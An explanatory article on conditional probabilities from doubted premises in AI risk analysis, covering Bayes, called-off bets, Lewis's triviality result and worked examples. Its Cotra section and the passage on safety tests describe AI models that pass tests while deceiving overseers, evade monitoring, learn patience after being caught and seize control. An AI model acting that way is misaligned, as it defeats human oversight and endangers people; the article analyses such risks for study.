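# Probabilities conditional on premises believed false in AI risk scenarios

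## What is a probability conditional on a premise?

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Analysts of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use such probabilities, asking, for example, how likely a catastrophe is if nobody puts safeguards on a powerful system, or if a system learns to deceive the people who test it. The analyst need not believe the assumption, or premise. Someone who expects AI companies to keep testing their systems for danger can still put the chance of disaster at 40% if they all stop. It is a mistake to dismiss this number as useless because its author rejects the premise, and also a mistake to forget the premise and conclude that the author gives disaster a 40% chance overall.

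### Probability as degree of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: the support that a body of evidence gives a claim, a particular person's confidence in the claim, and a physical tendency in the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. We can often estimate a physical tendency by counting past events, but there is no record of past losses of control to AI to count. An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is therefore primarily a statement of someone's confidence, which that person hopes is in line with the evidence. Philosophers call this confidence a degree of belief, or credence, and write it as a number from 0 to 1.

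Probabilities are traditionally interpreted through betting. If someone thinks $30 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, their degree of belief in rain is 0.3. For a conditional probability, the bet is void unless the premise comes true. This method works less well when the outcome is a catastrophe, because the winner may be unable to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who bet on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. One solution is to ask only what price a person considers fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

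Betting also shows why degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the case of someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation. That person will pay $75 for a $100 bet on the claim and $30 for a $100 bet against it. Only one of the bets can win, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. The rules of probability rule out such combinations but don't determine the initial probabilities, so two analysts can follow every rule and still give probabilities for the same catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred.

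### The ratio formula and the law of total probability

Write H for the premise and E for the outcome. The standard definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(E given H) = P(E and H) / P(H), provided that P(H) is greater than 0.

The formula gives the share of H's probability that also belongs to E. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) considers a random American from the 275 million alive on January 1, 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during the year, so the probability that this person died is 0.87%. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died, so the probability of death given that the person was 75 or older is 1.36/16.6, or 8.2%. That figure is uncontroversial even though the premise is probably false of this person, since only 6% of Americans were that old.

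The same calculation can also be done in two steps. The first step sets to zero the probability of every possibility in which the premise H is false. The second multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards. Someone who only supposes H then returns to the old probabilities, including the old P(H), whereas someone who learns that H is true keeps the new ones.

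Multiplying both sides of the formula by P(H) gives the probability that premise and outcome both come true:

P(E and H) = P(H) × P(E given H).

The rule is old. Thomas Bayes stated it in 1763, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) quotes his wording, in which the second factor is the probability of the second event "on the supposition that the first happens". Now, if E happens at all, it happens either along with H or without it. Adding the two cases gives the law of total probability:

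P(E) = P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not-H) × P(E given not-H).

The overall probability is thus an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the premise is to be true or false. Among Americans under 75, the death rate in 2000 was about 0.4%. Weighting the 8.2% rate by 6% and the 0.4% rate by 94% gives the 0.87% rate for the whole population.

### An invented example

Let H be the statement "all leading developers drop safety testing", and let E be "permanent loss of human control", meaning control over AI systems. Suppose that an analyst holds the following:

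- P(H) = 0.10
- P(E given H) = 0.40
- P(E given not-H) = 0.02

These numbers are invented, and nobody can currently supply firm ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of studies of the properties that could lead to loss of control, found that current and near-term models may have some of these properties, but that showing this would take stronger and more consistent evidence. The reviewers attribute the weak evidence to the immaturity of evaluation science and warn against taking it as a sign that the risk is low.

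By the law of total probability, the analyst's overall probability of losing control is

P(E) = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.04 + 0.018 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

Many people find this easier to follow as a count. Philosophers sometimes imagine the possibilities as a large number of equally probable "worlds", so that every probability becomes a proportion of them. Here 1,000 imagined futures are enough:

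| | Humans lose control | Humans keep control | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading developers drop testing | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| At least one keeps testing | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All futures | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Four numbers from this table are easy to confuse:

- P(H), the probability of the premise, is 100 futures out of 1,000, or 10%.
- P(E given H), the probability of the outcome given the premise, is 40 out of 100, or 40%.
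- P(E), the overall probability of the outcome, is 58 out of 1,000, or 5.8%.
- P(H given E), the probability of the premise given the outcome, is 40 out of 58, or about 69%.

A reader who takes the 40% for the analyst's forecast overstates that forecast almost sevenfold. It is also easy to swap premise and outcome, and so to mistake P(E given H) for P(H given E). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

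P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E) = 0.04/0.058 ≈ 0.69.

The probability of A given B can be very different from the probability of B given A. Of Americans aged 75 or older, 8.2% died in 2000, but 57% of the Americans who died that year were 75 or older. In the invented example, 69% is the probability that the developers all dropped testing, given that humans have lost control. The analyst still puts the probability that they will all drop it at only 10%.

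The probability that developers drop testing and humans then lose control, P(E and H), is 4%. This is a tenth of the 40% conditional probability, but changing "if" to "and" in a summary can confuse the two.

A more philosophical confusion is to read the 40% as the probability that the sentence "if all leading developers drop safety testing, humans lose control" is true. In textbook logic, such a sentence is true unless its first part is true and its second part is false. On that account the sentence fails in only 60 of the 1,000 futures, so its probability is 94%. But "if all leading developers drop safety testing, humans keep control" fails in only 40 futures, so its probability is 96%. Both are nearly certain only because the premise is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious objection to the textbook account as a guide to ordinary "if", since people need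 to tell believable conditionals from unbelievable ones even when they doubt the premise. Conditional probabilities let them do this by excluding the 900 futures in which the premise fails, which leaves a 40% chance of losing control and a 60% chance of keeping it.

The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that no single statement has a probability equal to the conditional probability under every assignment of probabilities. Strictly speaking, the 40% is therefore a judgement about E supposing H, rather than a measure of how likely any statement is to be true.

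### What it means for a premise to be false

People call a premise false when they think it is improbable, when they are certain it is untrue, or when it contradicts itself. Probability theory treats these three cases differently.

The ratio formula works as well for a premise with a probability of one in a million as for one with a probability of 10%. People often reason from improbable premises in everyday speech. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tells a departing partner that they probably won't need to call, but that if they do, they will need a phone number. The speaker doubts that a call will be necessary but is right that it would require a phone number.

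If an analyst is certain that the premise is false, P(H) is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined. For example, if the premise is that no AI developer has ever tested a system for safety, an analyst who is sure that some have done so has no futures left to count. People in this position usually ask instead what would have happened if the premise had been true, which may be a different question.

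A premise can be worth supposing even when its probability is zero. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is a coin of unknown bias. If someone spreads belief evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1, the probability that this chance lies in a given interval is the length of the interval. A single point has no length, so the probability that the chance is exactly one half is zero. Still, given that the coin is fair, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%.

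Philosophers disagree about how to handle such cases. Some follow Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi in treating conditional probability as basic and deriving the ratio formula from it. Others hold that anything possible should have a probability above zero, and would assign the fair coin an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

Even the Popper–Rényi approach gives no probability conditional on a logically impossible premise, because its axioms cover only consistent premises. For example, nothing that could happen fits the premise "All leading developers drop safety testing, and one of them carries on with it", so there is no future in which the outcome could occur or fail to occur.

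Most premises in AI risk analysis are neither contradictory nor known to be false. They concern what companies, governments and machines may do in the coming years, and an analyst who believes one is false usually gives it a low probability rather than zero.

### Why risk analysis produces so many conditional numbers

Analysts often start from a doubtful premise because of the method they use, rather than by choice. The survey *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as two linked tasks: building scenarios, each an ordered chain of events from a source of danger to a definite harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the steps are. One classic tool is the event tree, which starts from an initiating event and branches at each later point where more than one outcome is possible. In the survey's example,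 a company releases a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages, without sufficient safeguards. The first branch is whether somebody adapts the model for attacks. If somebody does, the next is whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they do not, the last is whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The probability at each branch is conditional on everything earlier in the tree, starting with the careless release.

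Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the probability of the whole scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a compact version from Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, and the probability of harm given the misuse. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the scenario has a probability of 1%. The last factor is conditional on the premise that the capability exists and someone misuses it, which the same analyst considers only 10% likely. Each further uncertain step makes the premise of the next one less probable, so anyone who fills in a long chain ends up estimating what happens in circumstances they do not expect.

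Modellers also get conditional probabilities from interviews with experts. Because data on past harms are scarce, they ask experts how probable a step is given a particular AI capability. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at tasks that a language model could solve and estimated the chance that attackers with access to such a model would succeed at one step of an attack. These estimates don't cover how likely attackers are to have that access.

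According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), most current models simplify the calculation by treating the steps as independent, which means using each step's overall probability as its probability given the earlier steps. The paper says this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection. When abilities go together like this, the later step is more likely given success at the earlier one than it is overall, so multiplying the overall probabilities understates the scenario's risk.

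## May one condition on a premise one believes false?

One may condition on a premise H that one believes false, as long as one gives it some probability, because the ratio formula requires only that P(H) be greater than zero. A low P(H) doesn't determine how that probability is divided between the outcome and its absence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is 90% certain that Sue won't get a job offer, and gives 9% to her getting an offer and accepting it and 1% to her getting one and declining. This person's probability that Sue declines, given an offer, is therefore 10%. If the person grew more pessimistic about the offer and halved both figures, that conditional probability would still be 10%.

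A person can reason from a premise they reject without being insincere, because supposing something is different from believing it. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, describe suppositions as propositions that people accept provisionally, for the sake of argument. People do this whenever they make plans or regret decisions. Eva and colleagues quote Bertrand Russell's remark that without supposition "inference would be inexplicable".

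### Called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave such judgements a meaning by comparing a conditional sentence to a bet with three possible results, as Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*. A bet on "if H, then E" is won if H and E are both true, lost if H is true and E is false, and called off if H is false. De Finetti likewise classed the sentence itself as true, false or, when H is false, "void". This was a first step towards his account of conditional probability, which he set out in a Paris lecture published in 1937.

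The invented analyst gives a 10% chance to all leading developers dropping safety testing, and a 40% chance to humans losing control if they do. A called-off bet on this costs $40. It pays $100 if all the developers drop testing and humans lose control, and nothing if they all drop it and humans keep control. If at least one developer keeps testing, the bet is off and the bettor gets the $40 back. If the analyst's probabilities held across 1,000 imagined futures, someone who placed this bet in each would pay $40,000. They would collect $4,000 from the 40 futures in which they win and $36,000 in refunds from the 900 in which the bet is off, so they would break even. The analyst can therefore call $40 a fair price while being 90% confident of getting a refund.

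Any other price would conflict with the analyst's own opinions. Suppose the analyst sells the called-off bet for $30. A bookmaker can then sell the analyst two ordinary bets at prices the analyst considers fair: $4 for a bet that pays $100 if the developers all drop testing and humans lose control, and $27 for a bet that pays $30 if at least one developer keeps testing. The analyst has taken in $30 and spent $31. If humans lose control after the developers drop testing, the analyst owes $100 and collects $100. If humans keep control after the developers drop testing, nobody pays anything. If some developer keeps testing, the analyst refunds $30 and collects $30. The analyst loses $1 in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss a "Dutch book."

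That loss is the $10 pricing mistake multiplied by the 10% chance that the bet stands. If the premise had a probability of one in a thousand, the same mistake would cost only one cent. Betting therefore gives a clear meaning to a probability conditional on a very unlikely premise, but it gives bettors little incentive to get that probability right. Cancelled forecasts are hard to score for a related reason.

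### Rejected hypotheses and refuted assumptions

Scientists routinely calculate probabilities from premises they later reject. Suppose a coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of at least nine heads is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Statisticians call this figure a p-value. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, explains it as how often results at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if the experiment were repeated and the hypothesis under test were correct. Statisticians commonly reject the hypothesis if the p-value falls below a threshold they chose in advance. The 1% figure still holds after they decide the coin is unfair, since it was their reason for deciding so.

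P-values show that it is respectable to calculate from an assumption one rejects, but many statisticians wouldn't count them as conditional probabilities. These statisticians are frequentists, who take probabilities to be frequencies in repeated experiments. For them a hypothesis is either true or false, so it has no probability and the ratio formula can't apply to it. Easwaran therefore recommends writing the probability they calculate as P(E; H), with a semicolon to mark the hypothesis as part of the background to the calculation.

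Bayesian statisticians do give hypotheses probabilities, so their practice is a closer parallel. Suppose someone starts out equally confident that the coin is fair and that it is biased and lands heads 90% of the time. The probability of exactly nine heads in ten tosses is about 1% for the fair coin and 39% for the biased one. Statisticians call these figures likelihoods. After nine heads, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability that the coin is fair from 50% to about 2.5%. This person now thinks the coin is almost certainly biased, but can still say that a fair coin would have about a 1% chance of landing heads exactly nine times in the next ten tosses.

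In a proof by contradiction, the premise turns out to be impossible. Imagine a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket is equally likely to win. On the standard axioms of probability, the chances of all the tickets must add up to 1. If each ticket has a chance of zero, the total is zero. If each has the same positive chance, the total is infinite. So the axioms rule out the lottery, and to show this one has to suppose that the lottery exists. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, uses the same step to prove that some sets of points can't have a probability at all. (De Finetti thought the lottery was possible and gave up the axiom about adding infinitely many chances.)

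Proofs of this kind justify reasoning from a premise that nobody believes, but not assigning a probability to the conclusion, because the conclusion either follows with certainty or doesn't follow. Called-off bets and Bayesian likelihoods are better precedents for a risk analyst's estimate of 40%.

### Cotra's baseline without countermeasures

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made an argument of this conditional form in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). By transformative AI she means AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future by speeding up science and technology. She argues that AI systems will more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions hold:

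- "Racing forward": AI companies try to build the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- "HFDT scales far": companies can build such models by training ever larger ones on many difficult tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgement. HFDT stands for "human feedback on diverse tasks".
- "Naive safety effort": companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

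She reasons that human judges make mistakes, so a model that understood its own training would sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Training would therefore favour models that appear safe in every test but deceive people when that earns more reward. Once a company set many copies of the model to work on research, people would lose track of what the copies were doing. The copies could then get more reward, or better achieve whatever other goals they had developed, by seizing control. If the company caught and penalised an early attempt, the model would probably learn to be patient.

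Cotra thinks it plausible that this kind of training will scale far enough. She makes the other two assumptions, about racing and naive safety efforts, "not because I believe they are true", but not believing them true is weaker than believing them false. She expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to race ahead, and thinks the racing assumption might prove accurate. If it does, she adds, the assumption about naive safety efforts may in effect be accurate too, because the least cautious developers would be ahead.

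She is much more doubtful about the story she uses as an illustration. In it, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex in one giant run and then releases it into a world that AI has not yet transformed. She calls this exact scenario "very unlikely" and expects slower progress, with several specialised models that companies keep training while people use them. She tells the simpler story because it is easier to explain and because she thinks more realistic details would change the conclusion only if they changed one of the three assumptions.

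If that last claim is right, her conclusion is conditional on three broad assumptions, at least some of which could well come true; otherwise, it is conditional on a story that she herself doesn't expect. She mentions one important possible exception. If other models nearly as intelligent as Alex already existed, they might supervise it better than humans could, though she doubts that this would be easy to turn into a reliable strategy.

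Cotra used this baseline because, in her experience, conversations about the probability of an AI takeover tended to turn to how people would respond to warning signs. Holding the response fixed let her ask what would happen without further precautions, and leave possible precautions for her colleague Holden Karnofsky to discuss in later posts. Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* takes the same form, arguing that disaster is likely "by default" if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

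The baseline also helps to locate disagreements. Cotra spoke to machine learning researchers who thought her scenario much more likely than she did, but thought the risk of ending up with dangerous, power-seeking models much smaller. In the notation used here, they gave a higher P(H) and apparently a lower P(E given H). If both sides had stated only an overall probability, these differences would have partly cancelled out, and neither side would have known what to argue about. Cotra calls her own claim about the conditional "narrow, but strong", and says she isn't confident even of that.

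### Premises with a probability of zero

The ratio formula leaves probabilities conditional on H undefined when P(H) is zero. Hájek argues that this makes it a bad account of what conditional probability is. He treats the formula as an analysis of a concept people already had, since they were judging how likely one thing is given another long before mathematicians wrote the formula down. Such an analysis fails if a conditional probability has a clear value where the formula gives none. This objection would not work against a definition, which is how textbooks present the formula, because definitions can't be refuted.

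In one of his examples, which comes from the mathematician Émile Borel, someone picks a point at random from the surface of a perfectly round Earth. Given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. But the equator is a line and has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

If one replaces the equator with a narrow strip around it and lets the strip shrink, the result depends on the strip's shape. A strip of even width gives one half, but a strip that is always wider in the west than in the east gives a larger number, however thin it becomes. One needs a reason to prefer the even strip, and the ratio formula doesn't provide one.

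Hájek favours the approach of Popper and Rényi, who treat conditional probability as basic. The overall probability of a statement is then its probability conditional on something that must be true, such as a truth of logic. Popper's version includes this multiplication axiom:

P(A and B, given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

If C must be true, one can leave it out, which gives

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

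When P(B) is above zero, dividing both sides by it gives back the ratio formula. When P(B) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(A given B) × 0, which holds for any value of P(A given B). So the equation allows a probability of one half for the western hemisphere, but it also allows one third. To get one half, we still have to appeal to the symmetry of the sphere.

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms made the ratio formula standard, knew about the problem and solved it differently. He defined conditional probability relative to an experiment that might reveal the premise, so the answer can depend on the experiment. Suppose the random point lies on a particular line of longitude, running from pole to pole. If someone learned this by measuring longitude, the line is the limit of a narrowing wedge that is widest at the equator, and the point has a 71% chance of being within 45 degrees of the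 equator. If they learned it by measuring the point's distance from the line, the line is the limit of a narrowing strip of even width, and the chance is 50%.

Easwaran agrees that cases like these need an answer, because they are common in science. A physicist may want to know the energy of a particle given the direction in which it left an atomic nucleus, although each exact direction has a probability of zero. Easwaran disagrees with Hájek about premises that someone has completely ruled out. Hájek holds that even after a coin has landed heads, the probability that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, is 1. Easwaran sees no clear meaning in such a probability, since nobody tests or updates a hypothesis they have eliminated. People who want to reconsider something they were certain of must first give up that certainty, and then they reason from their revised opinions.

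A premise about AI may have a probability of zero only because it is too exact, such as the premise that a system first surpasses human researchers at a particular instant. The analyst can then replace the instant with a month. More often, the analyst has no definite probability for the premise. Hájek asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads given that Joe tosses it fairly. The answer is one half, even for someone who has no idea who Joe is or whether he will toss it. Similarly, an analyst might have a view about what powerful AI would do without safeguards but none about how likely companies are to leave them out.

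Hájek takes this as further evidence that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability. Easwaran thinks the ratio formula can be kept, because it gives one half for heads whatever positive probability one assigns to Joe's tossing the coin. Hájek replies that this adds something to the formula and misdescribes a person who has no opinion about Joe. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because on both views the analyst can give the conditional probability without first settling on P(H). Some philosophers think people deciding what to do are always in this position. An executive considering whether to drop safety testing needs to know how likely a disaster is if the company does so, but doesn't need a probability that they will choose to do it.

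A logically impossible premise still gives no usable conditional probability, because both E and not-E follow from it. Each would have a conditional probability of 1, but the two must add up to 1.

### Premises with a probability near zero

One may condition on a premise with a tiny probability, but the resulting estimate can be very unstable. Suppose the premise, H, has a probability of 0.001, and let E be the outcome. If P(E and H) is 0.0002, then P(E given H) is 20%. If P(E and H) is 0.0008, it is 80%. An analyst who can't tell two chances in 10,000 from eight in 10,000 therefore can't tell whether the outcome is unlikely or likely given the premise.

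This happens because dividing by P(H) magnifies any error in P(E and H). The table gives the effect of the same error, 0.0006, for premises of different probability:

| P(H) | Resulting change in P(E given H) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 0.6 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 6 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 60 percentage points |

Errors in P(H) also affect P(E | H). If P(E and H) stays at 0.0004, lowering P(H) from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises P(E | H) from 40% to 80%.

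Computer simulations run into the same difficulty. If a modeller simulates 10,000 futures and the premise has a probability of 0.001, it will come true in only about ten of them. If five of those ten end in catastrophe, the estimated conditional probability is 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

An analyst can often avoid this instability by estimating P(E given H) directly. The probability of heads given that Joe tosses the coin is one half however rarely he tosses coins, because the figure comes from knowledge of coins rather than from dividing one tiny probability by another. Cotra's argument is also direct. She reasons from how companies would train a model to how the model would behave, so her conclusion would be no less precise if racing forward were very improbable. But her estimate is only as good as her account of what the training would do, and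 unlike with coin tosses, she had no track record to draw on, because nobody had trained anything like Alex when she wrote.

### Coherence, evidence and relevance

Coherence is a weak test of these estimates, because an analyst who gives humans a 1% chance of losing control if the developers all drop testing can be just as safe from a Dutch book as the one who says 40%. Choosing between them would require evidence about the world, such as experiments on AI systems that haven't been tested for safety, or a convincing argument about how control would be lost or kept.

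A well-founded estimate may also be irrelevant to a decision. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against conditioning on a false fact concerns using an estimate in such a decision, so one can accept the warning without objecting to the calculation. Cotra's baseline, if it is right, matters a great deal to a company that plans to rely on ordinary safety training alone. A company that has already adopted stronger precautions needs the probability of a takeover given those precautions. That probability could be far lower than the baseline or hardly lower at all, and the baseline doesn't determine which.

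## What does a high conditional probability say about the premise and the outcome?

On its own, a high probability of E given H is not evidence that H is true or that E will happen. Suppose the invented analyst tells a colleague only that humans have a 40% chance of losing control if all leading developers drop safety testing. The colleague can accept this and still give the premise any probability from one in a billion up to certainty. The colleague also doesn't learn how likely loss of control is if some leading developer keeps testing, which could be anywhere from almost impossible to almost certain.

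### Bounds on the overall probability

The colleague can say more once the analyst adds that P(H) is 10%. By the law of total probability,

P(E) = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × P(E given not-H).

The only unknown is P(E given not-H), which must lie between 0 and 1. If it is 0, P(E) is 4%. If it is 1, P(E) is 94%. The general rule is

P(H) × P(E given H) ≤ P(E) ≤ P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not-H).

The distance between the two bounds is P(not-H), so a conditional estimate limits the overall risk tightly only when the premise is probable. For a conditional probability of 40%, the bounds are:

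| P(H) | Lowest possible P(E) | Highest possible P(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 46% |

The analyst's overall figure, 5.8%, is near the bottom of its range because the analyst gives humans only a 2% chance of losing control while somebody keeps testing. That 2% usually gets too little attention. Raising it by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the overall risk, while raising the 40% by one point adds only 0.1. Someone who doubts the premise and wants a good overall estimate should therefore spend most of their effort estimating the risk in futures where the premise is false.

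The lower bound also works in reverse. Since P(H) × P(E given H) can't exceed P(E), anyone who states both a conditional and an overall probability has put a ceiling on the premise:

P(H) ≤ P(E) / P(E given H).

Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely if H is true and 5% likely overall must think H is at most 5.6% likely. If they also think H is 50% likely, they have to change at least one of the three numbers.

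### When the outcome is evidence for the premise

P(E given H) starts to bear on H once someone learns whether E happened. However high that value is, E counts in favour of H only if it is more probable given H than given not-H. In the running example it is twenty times more probable (40% against 2%), so learning that humans had lost control would raise the probability that the developers had dropped testing from 10% to 69%. Learning that humans had kept control would lower it to 60/942, or 6.4%. If humans were just as likely to lose control with testing as without it, learning either outcome would leave the probability at 10%. If humans had an 80% chance of losing control with testing, learning that they had lost it would lower the probability of dropped testing to about 5%.

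People who ignore this comparison often confuse P(E given H) with P(H given E). This mistake is called transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy when it happens in court. Suppose a forensic test matches one innocent person in a million, and the culprit could be anyone in a region of ten million people. A prosecutor who tells the jury that a matching suspect has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent has confused the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match. About ten innocent people in the region would match, along with the culprit, so without other evidence the suspect's chance of being innocent is about 10 in 11.

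It is easy to make the same mistake about AI systems. Cotra argued that training would favour models that appear safe in tests while deceiving people elsewhere, but it doesn't follow that a model that appears safe is probably deceptive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models are deceptive, and that deceptive models pass a safety test 95% of the time and honest ones 98% of the time. The probability that a model that passes is deceptive is then 4.9%, almost the same as before the test. Deceptive and honest models are both very likely to pass, so a pass is hardly evidence either way and gives little reassurance.

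### Three readings of "if"

The sentence "if all leading developers drop safety testing, humans lose control" can prompt three different numbers: the conditional probability, the overall risk, and the probability of the textbook "if". Logicians call the textbook "if" the material conditional, and it amounts to "not-H or E". The numbers respond differently when the premise becomes less likely and the two conditional probabilities, 40% and 2%, stay the same:

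| Reading | P(H) = 10% | P(H) = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, P(E given H) | 40% | 40% |
| Material conditional, P(not-H or E) | 94% | 99.4% |
| Overall risk, P(E) | 5.8% | 2.4% |

The middle row matches the upper bounds on P(E) in the earlier table because "not-H or E" is true in every future in which E happens, so E can't be more probable than "not-H or E". The probabilities in this row also rise as the premise becomes less believable, which is the familiar objection to the textbook account.

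An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the account, though. A bag contains two balls, and all anyone knows about their colour is that at least one is red. That is enough to conclude that if the first ball isn't red, the second is. Here "either A or B" does seem to imply "if not A, then B". But the inference can fail when people believe the "either–or" statement mainly because they believe one half of it. Someone who expects rain tomorrow should also expect rain or snow, but needn't think that if it doesn't rain, it will snow. The analyst's 94% has the same problem, since 90 of the 94 percentage points come from futures in which somebody keeps testing.

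The philosopher Paul Grice defended the textbook account by separating what is true from what is helpful to say. David Lewis illustrated the difference with a speaker who points at some safe mushrooms and says, "You won't eat those and live." The listener trusts the speaker and doesn't eat them, so the remark is true but misleading. Grice is right about conversation, but his point doesn't rescue the account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, because the problem also arises in what people privately believe. A person can be sure that nobody will eat the mushrooms and still reject the thought that anyone who did would die.

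Ernest Adams developed the main alternative from the 1960s on. Adams's thesis is that people should accept "if H, then E" to the degree that they find E probable on the supposition of H. On this view, the analyst should be 40% confident of the sentence, however unlikely the premise is. Frank Ramsey had described the procedure in 1929, writing that two people arguing over an "if" add the premise hypothetically to what they know and then argue about the outcome.

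The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reaches the conclusion of Lewis's theorem by a different argument, which fits the running example. Suppose some statement S always had the same probability as E given H. If S is true in every future in which some developer keeps testing, the analyst must give it at least 90%, far more than the 40% they give E given H. So S must be false in some of those futures. Now suppose a person has ruled out only the possibility that the developers all drop testing and humans keep control. This person is certain that humans lose control if testing stops, but can't be certain of S, because they haven't ruled out the futures in which testing continues and S is false. So no statement can always have the same probability as E given H.

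Lewis called this a "triviality result" because the probability that a conditional is true can always equal the corresponding conditional probability only if there are too few possibilities for any interesting uncertainty. Philosophers who think conditionals are true or false like other statements therefore have to accept that the two probabilities sometimes differ.

### Two mistakes in debate

People debating AI risk often mistakenly reject an argument because they believe its premise is false, or conclude that catastrophe is likely because the argument is strong.

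The first reply works against the argument "if H, then E; H; therefore E", which depends on H. But it doesn't affect the conditional or show that E is unlikely. A sceptic who convinces everyone that P(H) is only 10% has shown that the route through H contributes at most 10 percentage points to the overall risk. If the sceptic also accepts the 40% conditional probability and wants to bring the overall risk below 5%, they must show that humans have less than about a 1.1% chance of losing control while some developer keeps testing. Doubts about H don't support that claim, because it concerns futures in which H is false.

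The second mistake is to infer a confident forecast from a well-argued conditional. Adams proved that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the total uncertainty of the premises. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, and a conditional's is 1 minus the conditional probability. If someone is 90% confident of H and gives E a 90% chance given H, the premises have a total uncertainty of 20%, so E must be at least 80% likely. In the running example, the uncertainties are 90% and 60%, which add up to more than 100%, so the result sets no minimum above zero for the probability of E.

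To show that catastrophe is more likely than not by way of H, an advocate has to show that P(H) × P(E given H) is above one half. If the conditional probability is 90%, H must be at least 56% likely. If it is 40%, the product is below one half even if H is certain, so the advocate would need other routes to catastrophe.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. "It" is superintelligence, AI that is smarter and more capable than humans. A reviewer in *Book Review* adds to the premise that superintelligence is built "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The reviewer would put "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

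The longer premise matters because a conditional can be believable while a more detailed version of it isn't. A match will probably light if someone strikes it, but not if they dip it in water first. Likewise, the title claim doesn't imply that everyone would die if developers built superintelligence after discovering much better methods. Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he separates the title claim from the book's claims that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like today's methods and that people should take dramatic action to stop this until better methods exist. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the title claim an easy call but don't say the same about whether humanity will soon build such a system. They want to make the premise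 false, and a successful ban would do that without refuting the title claim.

Harms was answering a review by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and who puts the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger multiplies five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps:

- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them with human interests (30%).
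- More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
- No near-miss leads people to shut the AI down in time (40%).
- The AI is able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone (80%).

The blogger thinks even a 2.6% risk is outrageously high, and puts the chance that people build superintelligence at 90%, so barely disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether it will be built. Dividing 2.6% by 90% gives a 2.9% risk if it is built, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

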